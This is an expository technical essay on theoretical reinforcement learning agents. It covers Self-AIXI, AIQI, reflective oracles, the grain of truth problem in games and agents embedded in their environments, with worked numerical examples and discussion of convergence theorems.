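Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest V_ζ(h, a). This is the only maximum in the definition. (Catt and colleagues give later rewards geometrically lower weights, which the formulas above leave out.)

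In the lever game with two cycles, starting with R is worth 1.1 + 0.2s, where s is the probability of taking the best second action. AIXI acts as if s = 1, but Self-AIXI gets s from ζ, so its past choices can raise or lower s.

Predicting its own actions helps the agent in the hot room. If the history records the buttons the robot pressed, AIXI keeps going in, but Self-AIXI learns that it presses the right button only 60 per cent of the time, so it values the room at 0.6 and takes the detour, which is worth 0.7. The one-step rule would also help in the prize game with the two-cycle horizon. In the first cycle, cashing in is worth ½ and waiting is worth ⅔ times the probability that the agent cashes in next, so the agent would wait only if it were more than 75 per cent sure that it would then cash in.

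Catt and colleagues instead wanted to save computation. An agent that plans by search discards most of its work after each percept and starts again. Programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero, which learned to play board games at a very high level, keep some of that work by training a network to predict the moves their search recommends, then using the network to guide later searches. Catt and colleagues wanted a theoretical agent that takes this idea to its limit by predicting its own behaviour instead of planning.

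### The experiments

Catt and colleagues tested the idea by modifying MC-AIXI-CTW. The original agent completes its simulated futures with random actions, which made R look worse than L in the lever game. The modified agent predicts its own actions with a second context tree and uses them in its simulations instead. If it had learned the best second actions, its simulations would give R the correct value of 1.3.

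Both agents played five small games for 10,000 cycles each, with 500 simulations per decision. They took random actions 20 per cent of the time at first and about 7 per cent after 1,000 cycles. The table gives the average reward per cycle over the last 2,000 cycles.

| Game | Random simulated actions | Self-predicted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
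| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |

Catt and colleagues count three wins for self-prediction and two ties. Each figure comes from a single run, so we can't tell how much luck contributed to the apparently large differences in the last three games. The original agent can also reach optimal play in these games with more data and computation. Because the modified agent still searches a tree, the experiment tests whether a self-model improves simulations. It doesn't test Self-AIXI's distinctive feature, which is that it doesn't search at all.

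### The convergence claim

The main theorem concerns the gap between the highest value any policy could achieve under ξ and the value that Self-AIXI achieves. Along the histories that Self-AIXI produces, the expected gap tends to 0. Self-AIXI would then eventually do as well as AIXI, by AIXI's own standard. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The true environment is in the class that ξ averages over.
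- Self-AIXI's own policy is in the class that ζ averages over.
- Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy", a condition that Wyeth calls "reasonable off-policy".

The proof has two steps. By the second assumption, ζ learns to predict Self-AIXI's actions, just as ξ learns to predict percepts. Self-AIXI always takes the action with the highest value under V_ζ, so once ζ predicts that action, choosing it deliberately gains almost nothing over following ζ. Let β be the most that a single deliberate choice can still gain.

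The second step has to get from "no single choice helps much" to "no plan helps much", and this is where the third assumption comes in. Call the difference between the best possible value of a history and its value under ζ the *shortfall*. The assumption is that, on average, the worst next action leads to a shortfall at most 1 + α times as large as the agent's own next action does. The total shortfall is then less than

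β / (1 − γ(1 + α)),

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, this is about 18β, so it vanishes as β does. The bound requires 1 + α to be less than 1/γ, or about 1.11 in this case.

Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI satisfies the condition except in some exotic classes of environments. They didn't give an example of a policy class that contains Self-AIXI. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) used reflective oracles to provide one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They did not address the third assumption, which they noted nobody had shown to hold for any combination of policy and environment classes.

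### Sink or swim

Wyeth objects to that assumption with an example he credits to Diffractor, a pseudonymous researcher. An agent on an island wants to reach the next one. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Staying is worth 0.5, jumping in and swimming is worth 1, and jumping in and sinking is worth 0.

AIXI takes the maximum over its actions at the node where it is in the water, so it values the jump at 1 and jumps. An agent that predicts its own actions instead weights the outcomes by its probability p of swimming once it is in the water, so it values the jump at p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p.

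| Agent | Staying | Jumping | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | 0.5 | 1 | Jump |
| Self-predictor with p = 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Jump |
| Self-predictor with p = 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Stay |

The last agent is wrong about what it would do in the water. It would swim, because swimming is worth 1 and sinking is worth 0. But it never jumps, so it never sees itself swim, and p stays at 0.4 no matter how many days it spends on the shore. Its self-model can still predict every action it takes.

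In a single crossing, the shortfall after staying is 0, because nothing is left to decide. After jumping, it is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The off-policy condition requires 0.6 to be at most (1 + α) × 0, which is false for every α. To satisfy the condition, the agent would already have to predict that it would swim. Wyeth therefore objects that the condition nearly assumes the theorem's conclusion.

The swimmer's case resembles that of the agent that never tries lever R because it thinks R is probably bad. Wyeth finds the swimmer's case more jarring, since a designer could avoid it by having the agent plan ahead. But such an agent can't account for interference with its later actions. If cramp really made the agent sink 60 per cent of the time, p = 0.4 would be correct, and AIXI would keep jumping.

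### Updating on the jump itself

Catt and colleagues are inconsistent about one detail that can reverse the decision. When the agent considers an action, it can predict its later behaviour from the policy weights it has now, or from the weights it would have after taking that action. Suppose it has two ideas of what kind of agent it is:

- a brave one, with weight 0.4, which jumps with probability 0.9 and then swims,
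- a timid one, with weight 0.6, which jumps with probability 0.1 and then sinks.

With its present weights, the agent gives swimming a probability of 0.4 and stays. If it first updates those weights on the jump, the brave policy's weight becomes 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or about 0.86, and the agent jumps.

One equation in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* uses the present weights. Wyeth and colleagues think this is probably a slip, because it conflicts with the rest of the paper, and they define Self-AIXI with the updated weights. They note that the present weights would make the agent a kind of causal decision theorist that looks one step ahead, while the updated weights make it an evidential one.

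Updating on the jump helps here, but only until the agent has stayed at home once. Suppose a storm keeps it on the island for a day, and the history records this as its own choice to stay. Staying is nine times as likely under the timid policy as under the brave one, so the recorded stay cancels the evidence that a later jump would provide. The next day, the probability of swimming after a jump is back at 0.4. The agent stays, and each day it stays makes it look more timid and gives it more reason to stay again.

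### How much self-trust is enough?

If an agent's self-model is correct at every history, choosing one step at a time is as good as planning. The agent always takes an action with the highest current value, so a correct self-model gives all its probability to such actions. The average over actions in V_ζ(h) therefore equals the maximum, and the recursion becomes ordinary expectimax. In the swimmer's case, p is 1 and the agent jumps.

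But this requires correct predictions about situations the agent never enters. In July 2025 Wyeth published a theorem meant to need a much weaker assumption. It concerns an agent with joint beliefs that chooses one step at a time in a deterministic environment. According to the theorem, if the agent gives a weight of at least 1 − δ to the true environment together with its own actual decision rule, and δ is small enough, then the agent is within ε of optimal.

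Wyeth later marked the theorem as broken, and the notice was still there in late May 2026. The error is in a step that replaces the values of later histories with maxima, which fails because the agent may underestimate actions it wouldn't take. He suspects the theorem is false as stated, but that a special "cooperative" kind of reflective oracle might repair it.

The swimmer shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent's rule leads it to stay, and it gives a weight of 0.999 to the hypothesis that it follows this rule. The other 0.001 goes to a hypothesis in which it jumps and sinks. To evaluate a jump, the agent conditions on having jumped. The true hypothesis gave the jump a probability of 0, so its weight falls to 0 and the other hypothesis gets all the weight. The agent therefore values the jump at 0. It stays, as the true hypothesis predicted, and gets 0.5 instead of 1.

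The same happens with any positive δ. Jumping would prove to this agent that it isn't the agent it believes it is, so its trust in itself can't help it evaluate the jump.

A little randomness in the agent's actions removes the circularity. Suppose the agent acts at random 2 per cent of the time, so that it jumps with probability 0.01 even if it prefers to stay. After a jump, the true hypothesis now has a weight of 0.999 · 0.01, against 0.001 for the other, which gives it a probability of about 91 per cent. Under the true hypothesis, the agent swims with probability 0.99. Jumping is therefore worth about 0.9, and the agent prefers to jump.

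Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use random exploration to prove a convergence result for Self-AIXI without the off-policy assumption. Their version takes its preferred action with probability 1 − τ and otherwise picks any action at random. With two possible actions, each has a probability of at least τ/2 in every cycle. If τ = 0.1, any particular series of three actions has a probability of at least 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. An error in the agent's predictions of what would follow that series therefore causes an error at least 1/8,000 as large in its predictions of its actual future. Those predictions become accurate with experience, so the first error must disappear too.

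Kim and Lee still assume that the agent's policy and the true environment are in its hypothesis classes. Their agent also becomes only nearly optimal, because it never stops taking some actions at random. With τ = 0.1, the swimmer would learn to jump but would sink in 5 per cent of its crossings. The result therefore doesn't repair Wyeth's theorem, which was about an agent that trusts itself from the start. Kim and Lee's agent learns to trust itself by trying actions, which may do it permanent harm in an environment with traps.

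### AIQI: predicting the total reward

Kim and Lee mainly study *AIQI* (Universal AI with Q-Induction), an agent that has neither a separate self-model nor a model of its environment. The Q is researchers' usual symbol for the value of an action. AIXI and Self-AIXI predict percepts and calculate values from them, whereas AIQI directly predicts its *return*, the discounted sum of its rewards over the next H cycles, for each action it could take now. It takes the action with the highest expected return, except that with probability τ it picks an action at random.

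AIQI learns by comparing its past actions with the returns that followed. It can't yet compute the most recent returns, because they include rewards it hasn't received. AIQI therefore uses N predictors in rotation, where N is at least H, and each receives the returns of only every Nth cycle. With N = H = 3, the predictor for cycle 10 has received the returns of cycles 1, 4 and 7. The last of these covers the rewards of cycles 7, 8 and 9, which the agent has already received. Like ξ, each predictor is a Bayesian mixture, but it averages over rules for predicting returns rather than over environments.

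AIQI has no term for its later actions, but they affect everything it learns, because the return from an action depends on what the agent does afterward. One example is the lever game in which a mechanic resets the machine after every second cycle, with the return defined as the undiscounted sum of the two rewards from one machine. If the agent picks its second lever at random, the average returns are 1.05 for starting with R and 1.15 for starting with L, the same as in the random playouts, so AIQI would start with L.

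AIQI then learns the best second action after each payment from its occasional random pulls of R. Suppose it eventually takes that action 95 per cent of the time, and also chooses L after L 95 per cent of the time. The average return is then 0.95 · 1.3 + 0.05 · 0.8 = 1.275 after R and 0.95 · 1.2 + 0.05 · 1.1 = 1.195 after L. The machine hasn't changed, but AIQI now starts with R because it has become better at choosing the second action.

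The predicted return therefore combines a model of the environment and a model of the agent in a single number. AIQI can't separate them, so it can't tell whether an action had a low return because the environment is unfavorable or because it chose poor actions afterwards.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is *strongly asymptotically ε-optimal*. With probability one, the difference between the best possible value and AIQI's value eventually stays at or below ε, apart from a margin that shrinks to nothing. This holds in every environment of the class, provided that the settings are fine enough. For ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their conditions allow the following settings:

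- H = 66 cycles per return,
- N = 104 predictors,
- 1,000 possible levels for the return,
- random actions at most 0.1 per cent of the time.

No deterministic policy, including AIXI, can have this property for ε below ¼. Kim and Lee also prove that AIQI comes within ε of the best possible value under the mixture ξ, which is AIXI's own standard. Interacting AIQI agents that each meet the conditions eventually reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than ε by changing only its own policy.

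AIQI does worse than AIXI when it has to learn from someone else's behaviour. In a simplified version of Kim and Lee's counterexample, each episode ends with a reward of 1 if every action was A, 0.2 if the first action was something else, and 0 otherwise. AIQI learns from the record of a careless player that, after starting with A, keeps playing A to the end only 10 per cent of the time. It learns that starting with A is worth 0.1 and starting with anything else is worth 0.2, so it avoids A. AIXI would learn the rule for the rewards from the same record and play A throughout. Like the swimmer, AIQI rejects a good first move because it expects bad moves to follow, but here it expects them because another player made them.

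Kim and Lee ran a practical version of AIQI on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, with eight runs per game. It collected more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time. Comparing them this way favours AIQI, which doesn't search and so takes much less time per decision. AIQI ran for 100,000 cycles in each game, while MC-AIXI-CTW ran for 10,000 and had only 40 simulations per decision in the grid. The practical version set N equal to H, whereas the proof requires a larger N.

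The optimality proof also requires what Kim and Lee call a *grain of truth*. Each of AIQI's predictors must include, among the rules it averages over, the one that correctly predicts AIQI's own returns. This condition is hard to meet because those returns depend on AIQI's actions, which depend on the predictors. AIXI avoids this difficulty because its hypotheses don't have to predict its actions. Kim and Lee meet the condition with a reflective oracle, as Wyeth and colleagues did for Self-AIXI.

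## Variants whose hypotheses include the agent itself

AIXI's hypotheses don't have to include its own behaviour, but they face the same difficulty as AIQI's when the environment contains a second AIXI.

### The grain of truth problem

The proof that AIXI's predictions converge to the truth assumes that the true environment has a positive prior weight. In their 1993 work on learning in repeated games, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this condition a *grain of truth*. An environment that contains another AIXI doesn't meet it, because no program in AIXI's hypothesis class can compute AIXI's policy. Some program will fit any finite stretch of the second agent's behaviour, but the proof no longer guarantees that any single program will keep fitting as the stretch grows.

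Small classes can satisfy the condition. In the earlier game against B, each player gets 0.6 if both choose C and 0.2 if both choose D; otherwise, the one who chooses D gets 1 and the other gets 0. Let g_k be the policy that plays C before cycle k and D from then on, but switches permanently to D if the other player chooses D earlier. A player who is sure of facing g_5 does best with g_4, which switches one cycle earlier. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that a player who is unsure which of these policies the opponent follows also has a best reply among them.

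The property no longer holds if the class also includes tit for tat, which starts with C and then copies the opponent's last action. Every policy in the enlarged class responds to a D with a D. But a player who has just chosen C against tit for tat and seen a D should choose C again if enough cycles remain, because tit for tat will choose C next.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding the missing policy doesn't help for long. If agent 1's best policy is missing from agent 2's hypotheses, we can add it, but this changes agent 2's beliefs and may change its best policy. That new policy may be missing from agent 1's hypotheses, and adding it there may change agent 1's best policy in turn.

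More powerful hypotheses lead to the same regress. If the environment programs can consult a halting oracle, they can compute a nearly optimal version of the original AIXI. But the new agent has to average over programs that use the oracle, and none of those programs can compute its policy. Computing that policy would take a stronger oracle, one that answers questions about programs that use the first oracle. If the environments could use the stronger oracle too, the agent would again become harder to compute. The solution has to be a hypothesis class that already contains the agents that are optimal for it.

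### What a reflective oracle answers

A query to a reflective oracle consists of a program T that can use random numbers, an input x, and a threshold p. The question is whether T, given x, prints 1 with probability greater than p. T may consult the same oracle while it runs, so some queries are about the oracle's own answers.

When T always prints either 0 or 1, the oracle must answer yes if the probability of a 1 is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and it may choose at random.

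Some programs never print anything. Suppose T prints 1 with probability 0.5, prints 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle has a cut-off q between 0.5 and 0.7 and treats T as if it printed 1 with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q.

| Threshold p | Answer |
|---|---|
| Below q | Yes |
| Exactly q | Yes or no, possibly at random |
| Above q | No |

Wyeth and colleagues use this definition. Leike and colleagues allow any answers for thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7. In both versions the missing 0.2 goes to one of the two outputs, so the probabilities sum to one.

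A program can find q by asking about ½, then about ¼ or ¾, and so on. Ten questions narrow q down to an interval of length 1/1024, and none of them requires running T.

### The program that does the opposite

Questions about oneself usually lead to paradox. Let T be a program that asks the oracle whether T prints 1 with a probability greater than ½. If the answer is yes, T prints 0, and if it is no, T prints 1. (A standard construction gives a program access to its own code, so T can ask this.)

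Let a be the probability that the oracle answers yes. T then prints 1 with probability 1 − a, and there are three cases:

- If 1 − a is greater than ½, the oracle must always answer yes. Then a = 1 and T never prints 1, which is a contradiction.
- If 1 − a is less than ½, the oracle must always answer no. Then a = 0 and T always prints 1, which is also a contradiction.
- If 1 − a is exactly ½, the oracle may answer at random, and a = ½ is consistent.

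So every reflective oracle answers yes to this query with probability ½, because the query's threshold is ½. With a threshold of 0.8, the same argument would give 1 − a = 0.8, and the oracle would answer yes 20 per cent of the time.

### Why a consistent oracle exists

Finding an acceptable answer for one program is easy, but the oracle has to answer infinitely many queries about programs that query it about one another. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved in 2015 that such an oracle exists. They start with any list of answer probabilities, one for each query, and work out how the programs would behave if they received those answers. That behaviour determines which answers would have been acceptable. A reflective oracle is a list that is acceptable given the behaviour it causes.

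For the contrary program, the list has a single entry, a. If a is below ½, the acceptable entry is 1, and if a is above ½, it is 0. At ½, every entry from 0 to 1 is acceptable. The graph of acceptable entries against a runs along height 1, drops vertically at ½ and continues along height 0. The diagonal, where the acceptable entry equals a, crosses the vertical part. If the oracle had to give a definite answer at equality, the graph would have a gap there instead, and the diagonal would pass through it. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a similar crossing for the complete list.

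Unlike this proof, the procedure given by Leike and colleagues shows how to approach an oracle. At stage k, it assigns each of the first k queries an answer probability that is a multiple of 2^(−k), then runs the programs for k steps to check whether the answers are consistent so far. If they are, it moves on to stage k + 1, and if it gets stuck, it goes back and tries other values. Each stage has only finitely many options, so every early choice eventually stops changing, though the procedure cannot detect when. Some reflective oracles are therefore limit-computable.

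Reflective oracles are much weaker than they look. Leike and colleagues show that a reflective oracle can't be used as a halting oracle. If it could, a program could use it to calculate what a limit-computable reflective oracle would answer about that program, and then deterministically do the opposite.

### Reflective AIXI

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor introduced a version of AIXI with such an oracle in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2015). I'll call it reflective AIXI. In the form that Leike and colleagues give it, the construction has four steps:

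1. The hypothesis class consists of all probabilistic programs that may consult the oracle. The oracle completes each one, so its percept probabilities sum to one.
2. The agent averages over these environments with positive prior weights, just as AIXI does. The completed mixture is itself in the class.
3. With the oracle's help, the agent can approximate the expectimax value of each action as closely as it likes.
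4. The oracle chooses the action.

The last step deals with ties, which make exact AIXI hard to compute. With two actions, L and R, and values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent considers a program that prints 1 with probability

½ · (1 + V(h, R) − V(h, L)).

The agent asks the oracle whether the program prints 1 with probability greater than ½, and takes R if the answer is yes and L if no. In the lever game with two cycles, the scaled values are 0.65 for R and 0.6 for L, so the program prints 1 with probability 0.525 and the agent takes R. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly ½ and the oracle may answer at random, but both actions are then optimal.

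The whole agent is now a program with access to the oracle, so the class also includes environments that contain the agent, or several such agents. Leike and colleagues proved this in 2016. They also proved that the policy in step 4 is optimal, which the 2015 paper had stated without proof. If the oracle is limit-computable, so are the agent's action probabilities.

The hostile environment that keeps AIXI out of its own class is now harmless. Suppose the environment runs the agent's policy separately and gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action differs from the result. If the agent knows this and has two actions, L and R, and takes L with probability q, then L is worth 1 − q and R is worth q. The agent always takes the better action when there is one, so q must be ½, where both actions are worth the same and the agent gets ½ on average. The environment can run the agent's policy, but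 it can't reproduce the random answer that the agent received.

AIXI can represent death as missing probability, but the completion removes this option. When a program in this class stops producing percepts, the oracle supplies them, so the percepts never end. To consider its own death, an agent would need an explicit "dead" percept.

### What such agents do in games

If reflective agents know the game and one another's policies, they can all be optimal at once. Leike and colleagues show that the policies then form an exact Nash equilibrium and are optimal even after histories that never occur.

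Learning to play an unknown game is harder, because a grain of truth isn't enough for good play. In matching pennies, two players each choose A or B. Player 1 wins 1 if the choices match, and player 2 wins 1 if they differ. Suppose neither knows the game, or even that there is another player. If both have dogmatic priors, player 1 can repeat A, A, B forever while player 2 always chooses A, so player 1 wins 2/3 of the rounds and player 2 wins 1/3. Player 1 could win every round by always choosing A, and player 2 could win every round by repeating B, B, A. Neither switches, because each expects disaster if it deviates, even though both have a grain of truth.

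Agents that use Thompson sampling do better. Leike and colleagues show that, in any computable game, the probability that such an agent's policy is within ε of the best reply to the others tends to 1. The proofs are in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. The result covers only histories the agents actually produce, since they can't learn what would happen in others. Wyeth and colleagues add that the prior weights must sum to exactly one, because otherwise an attempt to draw an environment at random may never finish. AIXI's usual weights don't meet this condition.

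Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, also say that the 2016 paper didn't fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns Bayesian players who don't use Thompson sampling. They give a solution for repeated games in which the players know the rules and see each other's actions. Each player predicts the others with a mixture over all policies that a program with the oracle can compute, and plays a best reply to that prediction. Play eventually closely resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium.

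In matching pennies with impatient players, this means choosing A and B about equally often. However, a Bayesian player needs to randomise only when two actions have exactly the same value. Foster and Young based an impossibility result on this in 2001. If small random amounts are added to the rewards, exact ties almost never occur, so the players either fail to predict each other or miss a chance to exploit a predictable opponent. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class doesn't allow arbitrary real numbers as rewards, and that the oracle can create exact ties. The oracle's treatment of programs that never print affects every mixture, so it can shift the values of the two actions until they are equal.

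### A copy in the class is not a self-model

Reflective AIXI can represent its own computer exactly, so Christiano's Model 2, which simulates a whole universe, including the machine running the agent, can now be a complete hypothesis. But it still plans as AIXI does, taking a maximum at every later node. In the lever game with the fault, it values R at 1.3 if its hypotheses treat the selected action as the one carried out.

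The game against B shows the same thing. Suppose a reflective AIXI knows the rules and knows that B is an exact copy that makes its own calculation at the same moment. The agent then has a perfect model of its copy, but it uses this model only to predict B. If B chooses C with probability c, C is worth 0.6c and D is worth c + 0.2(1 − c) = 0.2 + 0.8c. D is better for every c, so both agents choose D and get 0.2.

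Self-AIXI does plan with a self-model. Wyeth and colleagues prove two theorems that put its own policy in the class that this self-model averages over. Both let the policy class consist of everything that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. They differ in the environments:

- In the first theorem, the environments don't use the oracle. The environment class must contain a mixture that dominates the class, and a program must be able to approximate the mixture's conditional probabilities to any chosen accuracy. This excludes the class of all environments with that property, since no program can list them.
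- In the second theorem, policies and environments share one oracle, which completes actions and percepts separately. The environment class can then include every computable environment, as well as environments that contain other agents of the same kind.

In both cases, a version of Self-AIXI whose policy class includes its own policy may have to randomise when actions tie. Neither theorem helps an agent that never tries the action it needs to learn about.

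### Agents that believe in universes

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead hold joint beliefs about universes, so they can treat their own actions as evidence about other agents.

In the game against B, suppose the agent considers four universes. Both players choose C with probability 0.4, both choose D with probability 0.4, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 0.1. Given that the agent chooses C, B chooses C with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The values are

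C: 0.8 · 0.6 = 0.48,

D: 0.8 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 1 = 0.36,

so the agent chooses C. If the two choices were independent, with probability ½ for each action, C would be worth 0.3 and D would be worth 0.6. With these rewards, the agent has to expect the same choice from B with a probability above 5/7, or about 71 per cent, before C becomes the better action.

The paper measures this connection as the *degree of functional similarity* of a universe that combines a policy π with an environment ν:

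S = log [w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν))],

where w(π, ν) is the prior weight of the combination, and w(π) and w(ν) are the total weights of the policy and the environment. In the example, a universe in which both choose C has S = log₂(0.4/0.25), or about 0.68 bits. A universe with different choices has about −1.32 bits, and the average is about 0.28. If S is zero for every universe, an agent of this kind behaves just like one with separate beliefs.

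A prior that favours short programs produces such connections automatically. Two agents that run the same code take fewer bits to describe than two unrelated agents, so the prior gives more weight to universes with similar agents. The paper proves that a Solomonoff prior over universes always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment. It also proves that joint beliefs predict at least as well as the corresponding separate ones on average over the prior, though they may learn more slowly in a world whose agents are less alike than the prior suggests.

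Two new kinds of equilibrium describe how these agents play. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is a best reply according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choice is connected to the others' choices. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents share the same, correct beliefs about these connections. Two copies that both choose C can be in an embedded equilibrium, although that pair of choices isn't a Nash equilibrium.

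The agents provably come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium under two main assumptions. The first is a grain of truth, which is harder to satisfy here than for AIXI because the true universe contains the agent's own policy. That policy depends on the prior, so changing the prior also changes what the prior must include. The second is a *grain of uncertainty*, which requires the mixture to give every possible history a positive probability. Otherwise, the agent couldn't evaluate actions it is certain not to take. Reaching an embedded equilibrium requires further conditions.

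These assumptions guarantee accurate predictions of what the agents do, but not of what B would do if the agent chose differently. If both players always choose C, the agent will learn that they do, but it will never see how B responds to a D. Its belief that B would answer with a D therefore depends on the prior. The agent could hold this belief even if B would choose C whatever the agent did, and so miss the reward of 1 in every round. This would still be a subjective equilibrium, but the agent would be cooperating because of a false belief about B.

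Not all of these agents use their self-model to plan. The one that plans without limit takes a maximum over its later actions, and its self-model merely comes to predict the result. Another plans only k steps ahead and evaluates everything after that by assuming it will act as its self-model predicts. When k = 1, this agent is Self-AIXI with joint beliefs.

To obtain the grain of truth, the paper extends reflective oracles to universes and offers an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class may consult. The inductor supplies the agents' predictions directly, instead of answering questions about what programs do as the oracle does.

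### The agent as bits on a tape

All of these agents still have separate channels for actions and percepts. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed these channels in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). Their agent is a string of bits on the environment's tape. The environment does the agent's computing and can read or overwrite the string at any time. The best agent is the string, up to some maximum length, that yields the highest expected utility when a designer places it on the tape.

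This definition maximizes only once, at the start, over the choice of string. It then averages over what the environment might do, including to the agent. In the lever game with the fault, a string that starts with L has a value of 1.2 and one that starts with R has a value of 1.1, so the designer installs one that starts with L. The Heating Up game is also easy to represent, because the environment can respond differently to a program that runs for ten steps than to one that runs for a trillion.

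But the knowledge about the agent belongs to its designer, whose probabilities predict what will happen to the string. The string itself may contain no model of anything. Wyeth and Hutter object that the framework assumes too little. The definition identifies the best string but doesn't describe how that string would learn or choose, so it offers no counterpart to the theorems about AIXI's predictions. A reflective agent has a definite method of learning and planning, but only because it keeps the boundary between agent and environment that Orseau and Ring removed.

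### Computing time and the choice of oracle

A reflective oracle lets agents reason about other agents as powerful as themselves, but it answers every query instantly, however long the calculation would take. A limit-computable approximation may take arbitrarily long to settle. Orseau and Ring limit the agent's length and let the environment determine how fast it runs, but they don't limit the designer's search for the best string. So none of these theories explains how an agent with a fixed amount of computing time should reason about itself or about others with the same limit.

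There are also many reflective oracles, and no theorem singles one out. Different oracles can complete the same silent program differently and so select different equilibria. Wyeth and colleagues note that some aren't limit-computable, since for any probability distribution over sequences there is a reflective oracle that makes it computable. The results about games assume that all players consult the same oracle. If two players had different oracles, neither would be guaranteed a grain of truth about the other.

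Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for separate players. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is more natural for Self-AIXI, which can use the same oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment, even if the environment never consults an oracle.
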